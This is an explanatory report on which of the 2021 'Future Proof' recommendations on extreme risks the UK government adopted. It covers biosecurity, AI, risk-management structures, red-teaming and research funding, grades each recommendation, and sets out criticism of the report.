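# The 2021 "Future Proof" report and what the UK government adopted from it

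## What the report asked for

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a plan for protecting the United Kingdom from global disasters, above all engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The report made 19 recommendations and asked the government to act on them within twelve months. In the more than five years since, British governments have done a good deal in the same areas. Some of this work closely matches the recommendations and some hardly matches them at all, but even a close match does not show that anyone in government was following the report.

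All three lead authors had worked in or advised government. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Eight specialists contributed to individual sections: Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett on biosecurity; Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung on AI; Sam Hilton on risk management; and Haydn Belfield on research funding. Leung was then at the AI company OpenAI, and the other seven gave an Oxford or Cambridge research centre as their affiliation.

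"Future Proof" was deliberately published as the UK was coming out of Covid-19. It compared this opportunity to 1945, when the memory of disaster made large reforms possible, and predicted that the public appetite for preparation would fade, much as immunity does after an infection. It was also timed for an upcoming Comprehensive Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets, so it put prices on its proposals.

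### Which risks, and why those two

"Future Proof" defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach and divides them into two classes. Global catastrophic risks could cause significant loss of life or value across the world. As a rough guide to scale, the report mentions disasters that kill 10% or more of the human population. Existential risks could cause humanity's premature extinction or permanently and drastically destroy its potential, with no meaningful recovery.

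The report repeats an estimate from Ord's book that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. Ord had already broken that figure down by cause in *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to a House of Lords committee. He put the chance at about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ.

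"Future Proof" says it concentrates on biosecurity and AI because they received much less attention in policy circles than climate change and nuclear security, which were better known. That reason does not depend on the numbers above, so a reader who thinks one in six is far too high can still accept the choice of subjects, as long as the two risks are not negligible.

Ord and colleagues used their own judgement to give each area a traffic-light rating for how much attention it was getting. Green meant that an area was already an extensive focus of policy compared with others, amber that it had some but limited focus, and red that government neglected it almost entirely. An area rated green could still pose a large danger, because the ratings measure only attention.

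Biosecurity got the worst rating, amber/red. "Future Proof" argued that ministers were preparing for another natural pandemic and paying too little attention to laboratory accidents and biological weapons. AI was rated amber because several new public bodies existed, but few resources went into the full range of risks that safety researchers worried about. Risk management was also amber, because the UK was fairly good at identifying risks but poor at holding anyone accountable for them. As an example, the report cited the most recent National Risk Register, the public list of major risks, which had estimated that an emerging infectious disease other than influenza would cause up to 100 deaths. Research funding was rated green/amber.

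### The 19 recommendations and their price

| Area | Recommendation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1. Make one body responsible for preparedness against all biological threats | £1 million a year |
| | 2. Offer a prize for clinical metagenomics (identifying unexpected pathogens from the DNA in a patient's sample) | £3 million, once |
| | 3. Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council and appoint a liaison officer between bioscience and security | £1 million a year |
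| | 4. Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and regulate the machines | No figure |
| AI | 1. Improve foresight and the tracking of progress in AI research | £600,000 a year |
| | 2. Bring technical experts into government through a scheme like the American TechCongress | £1.5 million a year |
| | 3. Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and promote that norm abroad | No figure |
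| | 4. Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lifetime | £200,000 a year |
| | 5. Update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems | No figure |
| Risk management | 1. Update the National Security Risk Assessment, adopt "three lines of defence" (separate owners, overseers and auditors of risk) and appoint a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3 million a year |
| | 2. Lead international work on resilience to all extreme risks | No figure |
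| | 3. Make red-teaming (testing plans by attacking them) normal, with a dedicated team | £800,000 a year |
| | 4. Lower the Treasury's discount rate for future costs and benefits, and adopt recommendations on fairness between generations | No figure |
| | 5. Create a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million a year |
| | 6. Fund an evaluation of how to make the electrical grid more resilient | No figure |
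| Research funding | 1. Give researchers free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial uses | £35 million a year |
| | 2. Invest further in AI safety research | No figure |
| | 3. Invest further in applied biosecurity research | No figure |
| | 4. Invest further in long-term forecasting and planning | No figure |

The yearly costs are £2 million for biosecurity, £2.3 million for AI, £14.1 million for risk management and £35 million for research, a total of £53.4 million. The £3 million prize is extra. The research money is all for computing power and makes up about two thirds of the yearly total. The other items come to £18.4 million a year.

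The total is too low in that it leaves out nine of the 19 recommendations, which have no price, and some of those, such as more research money, could be expensive. But it probably also counts some spending twice. Ord's evidence to the Lords costed his risk management scheme at £8.26 million a year, of which £4.12 million was for the three lines of defence. The other £4.14 million was for carrying out other proposals, including AI tracking, AI experts, a biosecurity liaison officer and a red team. *Future Proof* prices those proposals separately but still lists risk management at £8.3 million. If that is the old figure rounded, the sum counts about £4 million twice, and the true total is nearer £49 million. The £8.3 million may instead be a new estimate, since at least one other costing changed between the evidence and the report. The software safety authority went from £538,000 a year to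 £5 million.

"Future Proof" compares the £53.4 million package with the cost of Covid-19, which it puts at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. That figure comes from public borrowing. The official forecast of the 2020/21 deficit rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November, a difference of £339 billion. At £300 billion, the loss is about 5,600 times the price of the package, which would therefore pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a loss on that scale by roughly 0.02 percentage points. If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year and better preparation would save a tenth of the cost, the expected saving is £300 million a year, more than five times the outlay.

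This is a good argument for spending about this much on preparedness, but a weaker one for the particular list, because the largest item by far is computing power for AI researchers, and the cost of a pandemic is a poor guide to what that would be worth. The authors argued for it by pointing to the gap between academic budgets and those of AI companies, and to how little the world was spending on safety. In a comment published on launch day, *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, Belfield and Tildy Stokes repeated Ord's estimate that global spending on reducing existential risk was on the order of $100 million, less than yearly spending on ice cream.

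### What the government had already promised

Less than three months before the report appeared, ministers had published a review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. This was the UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, usually called the Integrated Review. Several of its commitments cover the same ground as the 19 recommendations:

- The government would "start developing a comprehensive national resilience strategy in 2021", and the strategy would take in low-probability, catastrophic-impact events.
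- A review of the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified list of the most serious risks to the country, was already underway.
- Officials were reviewing who in government should be responsible for biosecurity, and their findings would inform a revised biosecurity strategy.
- The Ministry of Defence would get an AI strategy and a new centre to speed up its use of AI. The government was also reviewing the country's wider AI needs for the next decade.

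The Integrated Review also named red-teaming as a capability to develop. Ord and colleagues already knew of these commitments, welcomed them, and offered their report as a guide to filling in the details. The later publication of a resilience or biosecurity strategy is therefore not evidence of their influence. Any influence they had should show in what such documents contain.

The report's influence is hard to trace because many of its ideas were in circulation before June 2021. Ord had proposed the three lines of defence, the eight risk units in departments and the independent institute before the Integrated Review came out. He had also proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser for the role that the report later gave to a Chief Risk Officer. A parliamentary committee had called for a national centre for biosecurity in December 2020, and the government had declined to accept the idea in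 March 2021.

The people involved also overlapped. The committee that produced the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) had begun work in October 2020, and two of its members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, endorsed *Future Proof* in statements that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) printed at the front. When ministers later agreed with that committee, they may have been agreeing indirectly with Ord, or with something its members had believed for years. Ministers were using similar language too. Soon after *Future Proof* was published, Ord and Dannreuther, in CLTR's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, praised the minister Penny Mordaunt for having spoken that week about extreme and existential risks. A later paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also titled *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, continued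 the lobbying after the Lords committee had finished, directing officials to *Future Proof*'s costed recommendations.

It makes sense, then, to grade what the government did before asking about causes. A recommendation counts as adopted if by December 2026 the government had done in substance what it called for, under any name. It counts as partly adopted if the government had done a weaker version, delivered one part of a larger request, or made a commitment without yet setting up a working body or rule to carry it out. Otherwise it counts as not adopted. The middle grade covers a wide range of outcomes because some recommendations combine several requests. The one on international leadership, for instance, contains a spending target, a system of crisis finance, a network of chief risk officers and a treaty.

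The grades do not show whether the report caused the government to act. Crediting the report requires separate evidence, such as an official document that cites it, testimony from someone involved in the decision, or a distinctive detail with no other likely source. It is not enough that an action came after June 2021, especially if the government had already promised it in March.

### Reception and criticism

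The early response was warm, and much of it came from people who already took the subject seriously. Other endorsers included Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security, and the former cabinet minister Oliver Letwin. In the United States, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders around the world and treated the creation of that post as its most important proposal. Matthew Clifford, of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, had Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis on his podcast a week after the report came out.

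The science writer Tom Chivers (2021), who had written a book partly about existential risk, called the package a worthwhile bet. He put its cost at under £50 million a year, which is the total without the apparent double counting. His reservations were small. He was slightly sceptical of the surveys in which AI researchers gave a one in six chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, because only about a third of those asked had replied, and he thought the authors could have done more to bring outside experts into government.

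More serious criticism targeted the school of thought behind the report. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism (the view that humans becoming more than human has value), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else in a choice). They count Ord's book among its leading texts. Citing *Future Proof*, they also name CLTR as a think tank that passes these scholars' advice to the UK government.

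They first object to how existential catastrophe is defined. If it includes losing humanity's "potential", somebody has to decide what that potential is, and the founding texts define it as reaching the highest feasible level of technology. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would also be a catastrophe, and they doubt most people would agree. They also object to a small group, based at a few elite universities and funded largely by the very rich, pressing its advice on powerful decision-makers without a check from the public, and they want citizens' assemblies to judge such proposals. Finally, they warn that fear of catastrophe can be used to justify harmful remedies such as mass surveillance.

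The point about definitions applies to *Future Proof*, whose wording on existential risk follows the founding texts closely. The point about who was giving the advice also applies to a fair extent, although Ord and colleagues wanted long-term strategies to be based on broad public consultation and scrutinised by a select committee. The warning about harmful remedies fits badly, since none of the 19 items resembles mass surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field for studying threats and neglecting vulnerabilities, but *Future Proof* proposed adding a vulnerability assessment to the NSRA. Kemp co-wrote one of the papers on the report's recommended reading list.

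Cremer and Kemp note that Ord calls AI the most speculative of the major risks in his book, and AI accounts for more than half of the one-in-six estimate. In their follow-up, Ord and Dannreuther had called the figure a rough estimate and based their argument on what would follow if it were even roughly right.

A simpler answer to the charge of longtermism is that most of the recommendations do not depend on it. A government that cared only about people now alive would still want to detect an unknown virus in its first few patients or find out whether the grid would survive a solar storm, and the Covid-19 calculation excludes future generations. The clearest exception is the proposal to set the "pure time preference" component of the Treasury's discount rate to zero, so that a benefit would not count for less merely because it comes later. That is an ethical position, which has to be argued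 for on its own merits.

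## How government manages extreme risks

The National Risk Register (NRR) estimated that a new infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Ord and colleagues argue that this underestimate affected planning, because departments plan against the scenarios in the register. Officials had prepared mainly for influenza, and even their influenza strategy had no plan for a lockdown.

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact. In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, Ord (2021) drew on work by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon to explain that the NSRA left out low-probability and emerging risks and relied too heavily on recent events. For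 example, officials added volcanic ash only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was evidence of a similar event from the 1700s.

The pandemic entry in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is now very different. Its scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, with a 5–25% likelihood and the highest impact score. This corrects the particular mistake in the earlier entry, but Ord and colleagues were more worried that nobody outside the responsible department had the job of checking whether its plans were any good.

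### Three lines of defence

Their remedy, the "three lines of defence", came from industry, where separating the owners, overseers and auditors of risk is common, particularly in finance.

"Future Proof" proposed eight Risk Ownership Units as the first line of defence. Each would have two to six civil servants, based inside departments, who would handle extreme risks day to day. Ministers would stay accountable for the risks in their departments. The second line would be an Office of Risk Management, ideally an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then planned for emergencies. A Chief Risk Officer would run the office, with powers to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans. The office would also run regular vulnerability assessments of how strong existing protections are and how fast a disaster would unfold.

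The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of government and accountable to Parliament. Its staff would have security clearances to read the classified material. It would publish a report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review. Ord and colleagues wanted it to have an endowment to protect it from later cuts.

"Future Proof" used the electricity grid as an example, and Ord's costings show who would have done the work. If the danger were a severe solar storm, a two-person unit in the business and energy department, costing about £182,000 a year, would own the risk and prepare the plan. One official in the Chief Risk Officer's team, whose job would also cover international risks, would check whether the plan was fit for purpose. If it was not, the Chief Risk Officer could press the minister to fix it. A grid specialist at the Institute would then make a separate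 assessment, look for flaws in the department's plan and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose office would be responsible for implementing them. The four people would together cost about £340,000 a year.

On Ord's figures, the whole structure would have employed 48 people: 24 in the units, 11 in the Chief Risk Officer's team and 13 at the Institute. The Institute would have needed about £1 million of the £8.3 million a year in *Future Proof*. The endowment would have to be about £25 million to yield £1 million a year at 4%, and the costings don't include that sum.

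New risk bodies could become isolated, leaving the rest of government to treat catastrophic risks as someone else's responsibility. Ord and colleagues replied to this objection that the problem was "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". They argued that long-term risks lose out to urgent ones when no single person is responsible, and that without outside checks nobody makes the risk owners act. They also wanted the units to belong fully to their departments, and an Oversight Committee to bring the three lines together. As a cheaper option, they suggested giving the audit role to the National Audit Office, which would have been independent but lacked the specialist knowledge.

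That is a good answer on auditing but a weaker one on the Chief Risk Officer, because British officials are accountable to ministers and this one would have been holding ministers to account. Ord saw the difficulty and wrote that the post would need strong and vocal support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. In practice, the prime minister of the day would largely have decided how much power the officer had.

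### The 2022 Resilience Framework

The government published its Resilience Framework, a plan running to 2030, in December 2022. It covered some of the same ground:

| Line of defence | *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Resilience Framework, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First: owning risks | Eight specialist units inside departments | A promise of clear ownership for all risks, including catastrophic ones |
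| Second: overseeing the owners | An Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer | A Head of Resilience, a Resilience Directorate and a sub-committee of the National Security Council |
| Third: independent audit | An endowed institute accountable to Parliament | No equivalent body; ministers make an annual statement to Parliament |

Further down the table, what the government adopted matches the report's recommendations less closely. An annual statement gives Parliament a regular opportunity to ask questions, but in it the government reports on its own work.

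The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published the same week as the framework, welcomed it as a first step but listed six areas that needed more work. It said the framework still did too little to separate owning risks, overseeing them and checking them, and did not mention a Chief Risk Officer. The think tank thought the Head of Resilience might become one if given real oversight powers and a second reporting line to the chair of an independent institute. It cited the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body outside government that reports to Parliament, as a model.

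It also called for more on AI, climate and biosecurity, partly as a criticism of the government's retreat from earlier plans. In July 2021 the minister Penny Mordaunt had planned a full strategy that would be a "fundamental step change", and had spoken of humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. Eighteen months later those subjects had much less prominence. It was also unclear where the money to fill gaps would come from.

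### The independent body

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, also thought outside scrutiny was weak. Before the Framework came out, it had interviewed officials and outside experts about preparedness. It concluded that departments struggled to give risks priority over daily pressures and that the centre of government coordinated them poorly. With so little outside scrutiny, preparedness was generally properly assessed only when a crisis came.

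The House of Lords committee on risk planning, which had received Ord's proposal as evidence, reported in December 2021. It called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The government replied in March 2022, but the Framework it published that December included neither the office nor the officer. The committee also argued that government should spend less effort on forecasting separate disasters and more on general resilience, which helps whatever happens, whereas *Future Proof* recommended dedicated people for particular extreme risks. Both approaches need an auditor, but the auditor would check different things under each.

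In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. The government replied in January 2025 and has since opted for something lighter. The UK Government's *Resilience Action Plan*, published in July 2025, takes an "all hazards" approach that is closer to the Lords committee's thinking than to Ord's. A year later the Cabinet Office's implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), described a programme in which independent panels of experts from outside government will examine the government's preparedness for the crises that would do most damage across the whole system, and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

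These panels are the closest the government has come to a third line of defence, and they could be useful. But the Cabinet Office designed the programme and convenes the panels, and it also leads the system they are meant to judge. An endowed institute could have chosen its own subjects and kept asking difficult questions after ministers lost interest.

One of the other two lines is the "lead government department" for each risk, which assesses the risk and makes sure that plans exist. The Cabinet Office describes this as an established way of working, so it owes little to *Future Proof*. Officials are writing fuller guidance on what lead departments must do, due in autumn 2026. The other line is oversight by the COBR Directorate, named after the government's crisis committee. The Cabinet Office created it in 2025 by merging the Resilience Directorate, which worked on long-term preparedness,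 with the unit that runs the immediate response to emergencies.

The merger may help the people who plan for disasters learn from those who deal with them. It also recreates the problem that Ord and colleagues wanted to fix, that urgent work crowds out the rest. In the year to July 2026, the government's crisis structures dealt with drought, two terrorist attacks, three severe storms, a war in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and the evacuation of more than 20 Britons from a ship with hantavirus on board. A risk with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening that year probably got little attention.

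The government still has no Chief Risk Officer. It is funding five Chief Resilience Officers, but they lead emergency planning in particular areas, such as Greater Manchester and Suffolk, and have no authority over Whitehall departments.

The government has made more progress on the remaining part of this recommendation, updating the NSRA. Officials now revise risks on a rolling basis, and panels of experts with independent chairs challenge the results. A further review of the method is considering using several scenarios for each risk, with changes to follow from 2027. The government also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check of how well 23 response capabilities would cope with the worst-case scenarios. This resembles the vulnerability assessment in *Future Proof*. The similarly named Risk Vulnerability Tool instead estimates how many people a disaster would hit especially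 hard. Overall, the first risk-management recommendation is **partly adopted**, because the assessment has improved but the government has not created the Chief Risk Officer or the Institute, the most distinctive parts of the proposal.

### How far ahead the government looks

The NSRA used to assess risks over the next two years. In 2022 the government extended this to five years for some risks. According to the UK Government guide, the period is now five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two for malicious threats, which can change much more quickly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, and suggested that these might need their own register.

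Assessing a risk over a longer period can raise its likelihood score. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century is roughly 0.1% a year if spread evenly. That makes 0.2% over two years, 0.5% over five years and about 2.5% over 25 years. On the register's five-point likelihood scale, the five-year figure scores 2 and the 25-year figure scores 3. The even spread probably understates the difference, since a danger that depends on future technology should be greater in later years, and a five-year assessment can entirely miss a threat that is ten years away.

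Even so, a score of 2 would not disqualify a risk, because the register allows for unlikely events with terrible consequences. The bigger obstacle for AI is that the government classifies its effects as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down security, the economy or the way of life over many years. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the 2023 register to handle them separately.

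That separate process led to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It has 26 entries under seven themes, one of which is biosecurity. Its contents list puts the "use and capability" of AI under technology and cyber security, alongside subjects such as reliance on digital platforms. The analysis goes some way towards the separate register that the think tank had suggested, but the subjects are different. It covers fraud, demographic change and pollution, which are serious long-term problems, but few people would put them in the same class as human extinction.

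Loss of control, where AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily restore it, does not fit neatly on either list. AI may become more capable gradually, but an actual loss of control could be a sudden emergency. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the NRR would include such scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He said that the government kept all the entries under review, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's own AI risk register already included loss-of-control scenarios.

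So part of the government was already considering the possibility. Listing it in the National Risk Register would add a lead department, a public worst-case scenario and a score that planners could compare with those for floods and pandemics.

The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), and the official guide lists 95 in all. The additions include interference in the democratic process, a cyber attack on the water supply and a "digital resilience failure" of the kind that caused the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The guide has no entry for loss of control of AI. It mentions that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier, and treats AI as a chronic risk whose effects on acute events the owners of other risks must take into account. This is useful for risks that already have an owner,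 such as cyber attack, but it does not provide a plan for an emergency that begins with an AI system. By October the government had begun work on responding to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), though this did not change the July register.

### Red teams, the grid and the longer term

*Future Proof*'s third risk-management recommendation was a permanent red team of experienced people with security clearance, who would run frequent exercises on scenarios such as the loss of a major cloud provider or the release of a virus. Ord and colleagues also warned that poor red-teaming could give false reassurance, and that publishing the weaknesses it found could be dangerous. The Cabinet Office says the government set up its first dedicated red-teaming function for the 2026 National Capabilities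 Assessment, with help from the Government Office for Science. The red team tested all 23 capabilities. The government has also run Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic exercise, over three main days, and plans a national home defence exercise for 2027. The recommendation is **partly adopted**, because a red team that reviewed one assessment falls short of a permanent team with its own regular programme.

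The sixth recommendation was to fund a comprehensive evaluation of how to make the electricity grid more resilient to natural and human threats. The evaluation was to propose specific measures, with timetables and an estimate of the resources needed. In November 2025 the government responded to an official report on the failure of the North Hyde substation, and in June 2026 it published a four-year cyber security strategy for the energy sector. It also promised an Energy Resilience Strategy before the end of 2026. The recommendation is **partly adopted** because the government has done this narrower work and promised a broader strategy.

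The fourth recommendation concerned the discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a policy is worth its cost. *Future Proof* called for a lower rate that also fell faster in the long run. At the 2021 rate of 3.5%, a benefit worth £1 million in thirty years' time counts as about £356,000 today. At 2.5% it would count as about £477,000. The report also raised a technical objection that does not depend on any view about future generations. Discounting usually assumes that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but a big enough disaster would leave them poorer. The recommendation remains **ungraded** because the resilience plans of 2025 and 2026 are not where changes to Treasury appraisal would appear.

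The second recommendation, to lead the world on extreme risks, was the most ambitious. Ord and colleagues wanted countries to commit a fixed share of national income to these risks, as NATO members do for defence, and to agree in advance how to pay for crises. They also proposed annual meetings of chief risk officers from around the world and a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, an idea from the barrister Guglielmo Verdirame. The UK would begin by building an alliance with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its academic allies later suggested starting with lighter arrangements among UN members, as a step towards the treaty. By December 2022 the think tank was asking for a multilateral forum on extreme risks and saying the UK could do more to lead.

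This recommendation is also **ungraded**. Britain was supposed to set an example by appointing its own Chief Risk Officer, and that part has clearly not happened as planned. The grade would depend on British diplomacy on the other parts since 2022, and a domestic resilience plan contains little information about that.

The last item, the fourth research recommendation, was more money for long-term forecasting and planning. Ord and colleagues wanted forecasters to make numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, and to compete in tournaments like those developed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They thought Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's internal forecasting platform, might lead the work. They also wanted officials to learn to make plans that can change as the future becomes clearer, as the Thames Estuary flood plan does. The closest recent development is a three-year research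 programme on how the decline of ecosystems could threaten British security, which includes work on early warning. Because the programme covers only one risk, it doesn't show whether the government has put more money into forecasting methods in general, so this recommendation too stays **ungraded**.

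## Protection against biological threats

Ord and colleagues feared that the government would respond to Covid-19 by preparing only for another natural pandemic. That would be "fighting the last war", a mistake planners had already made with influenza. A laboratory accident or a deliberate attack could do more damage than Covid-19, and they thought human-caused pandemics were the greater worry over this century because advances in biotechnology were increasing the danger. They found it "both striking and disappointing" that the Integrated Review barely mentioned such disasters while putting much more emphasis on nuclear weapons.

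The government responded mainly through its *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, which runs to 2030 and covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together. Planning has since moved away from a single disease. According to the government's latest progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), Exercise Pegasus simulated a new enterovirus, one of a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis. Officials are now working on response plans for each of the five main routes of transmission. A consortium of laboratories led by defence scientists is also developing ways to tell whether an outbreak began naturally, by accident or on purpose. So the government has largely accepted the general argument of *Future Proof*, but has followed its specific recommendations less evenly.

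### One body for all biological threats

The first recommendation was to make one body responsible for preparedness against every kind of biological threat. Ideally this would have been a new National Centre for Biosecurity, which would have set strategy and brought together experts from many disciplines. Its budget of £1 million a year would have paid for a small office and no large laboratories. The government now divides the centre's four proposed priorities among several departments:

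| Priority of the proposed centre | Who leads the nearest work under the 2023 strategy |
|---|---|
| Prevent and counter biological weapons, treating them as comparable to nuclear ones | The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre |
| Develop defences, especially tests that can detect any pathogen | The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), with the health department on vaccines |
| Promote responsible biotechnology around the world | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), until its abolition in summer 2026 |
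| Develop talent and collaboration | The health, science and business departments jointly |

The Cabinet Office is in charge of the strategy. HSToday's *UK to launch biothreats radar while addressing the risks of biotechnology* reported in 2023 that the strategy created a Senior Responsible Officer to oversee its delivery to 2030 and a Biological Security Coordination Unit in the Cabinet Office. The government also promised a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament. The unit is now in place, and senior officials from across government meet every quarter to review progress.

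UKHSA, the public health agency set up in 2021, has the narrower job of leading on disease surveillance, rapid diagnostics and public information. "Future Proof" had suggested that UKHSA might take on the whole task, but considered it more important that the responsible body cover the full range of threats. By that test this recommendation is **adopted**, because one minister, one senior official and one central unit are now responsible for all of them.

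Responsibility is still spread more widely than it would have been under a national centre. Nine departments and agencies lead the strategy's 15 outcomes, alone or jointly, and the Cabinet Office leads only four. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was disbanding the technology department, which had written the DNA screening policy.

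External scrutiny also looks weaker than the strategy set out. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was "especially delighted" that the strategy included an external advisory board as an audit function, which it compared with the three lines of defence in *Future Proof*. But the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) describes assurance by a group of departmental chief scientific advisers. They may well be rigorous, but they work for the departments whose plans they review.

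The government has also announced a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which is mostly a building programme despite sounding like the proposal. The network is to receive over £1.83 billion: £1 billion for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge, £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down and £250 million over this Parliament for a third site. (The UK government report's summary puts the third site at Harwell, but elsewhere the report puts UKHSA's new centre at Harlow.) These laboratories could matter a great deal in an outbreak, but none of them is responsible for directing other departments.

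### Finding an unknown pathogen early

Most diagnostic tests look for particular microbes that a doctor already suspects, so they can miss a new one. In clinical metagenomics, a laboratory instead sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample, and software reports the closest matches in a database of known pathogens. A new virus appears as a close but inexact match. Ord and colleagues argued that the method would immediately have identified the virus that causes Covid-19 as new but related to the coronavirus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak.

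Future Proof estimated the cost at about £100 a sample and expected that doctors would eventually send in any case that standard tests could not explain. No tool could yet turn the raw data into something a clinician could use, so the report proposed a prize of about £3 million for the first group to build one. With a prize, the government would not have to guess which team would succeed. Contestants would also spend their own money, partly because people overestimate their chances of winning.

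The government directly funded a programme, led by the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', that uses metagenomics to diagnose severe respiratory illness in intensive care. In July 2025 ministers planned to expand it from 10 NHS trusts to "up to 30" within a year. By July 2026 it had reached 18 sites, and the government had moved the target of 30 to the following year. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

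Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national surveillance system run by UKHSA. Over the winter of 2025–26, the system analysed about 900 samples and found microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of them. That is a good result for ordinary infections, but most hospitals are still outside the system, so whether it would catch a new virus in its first few patients depends heavily on where they fall ill.

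The government has **partly adopted** this recommendation. The working service is more valuable than the software tool the prize would have paid for, but neither implementation report lists a prize, and doctors across the country cannot yet send in whichever cases puzzle them.

### A leadership council that became an advisory panel

Biotechnology is often "dual use", meaning that the same technique can be used in medicine or in a weapons programme. Ord and colleagues thought that scientists and security officials talked to each other too little about this. They proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council where government, academia and business would develop policy together. The council would also help ensure that biosecurity had enough money and expertise. They also proposed a liaison officer to build relationships with the police, the intelligence agencies and researchers. The United States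 already had an equivalent officer.

The 2023 strategy included a Biological Security Leadership Council, nearly the same name as the body proposed in "Future Proof". DSIT set it up that year and later renamed it the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a minister and former government chief scientific adviser. He confirmed in *Genetics* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that its members come from industry, universities and think tanks, and include the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The panel had met six times by July 2025 and has since taken on a second group of outside experts.

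The panel has some influence, as DSIT issued its guidance on DNA screening on the panel's recommendation. But the panel deals with responsible innovation in engineering biology, which is only one part of biosecurity, and it was set up to advise one department. The UK government does not describe it as having the role in securing money and expertise that Ord and colleagues wanted, and neither implementation report mentions a liaison officer. The recommendation is **partly adopted**.

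### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA and whether the requested sequence raises concern before they fill the order. Desktop synthesis machines complicate screening because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order.

Ord and colleagues wanted all DNA synthesis, including imported orders, to be screened to a stricter standard than the industry's most widely used protocol. They also wanted DNA synthesis machines, which already needed an export licence, to be regulated. They were slightly inconsistent about whether screening should be compulsory, saying that companies should be "required" to follow guidelines but then that the UK should push for regulation if self-regulation could not achieve full coverage.

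The government began with self-regulation. In October 2024 it published DSIT's voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). The government has since said that wider access to synthesis "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", a much milder assessment than *Future Proof*'s.

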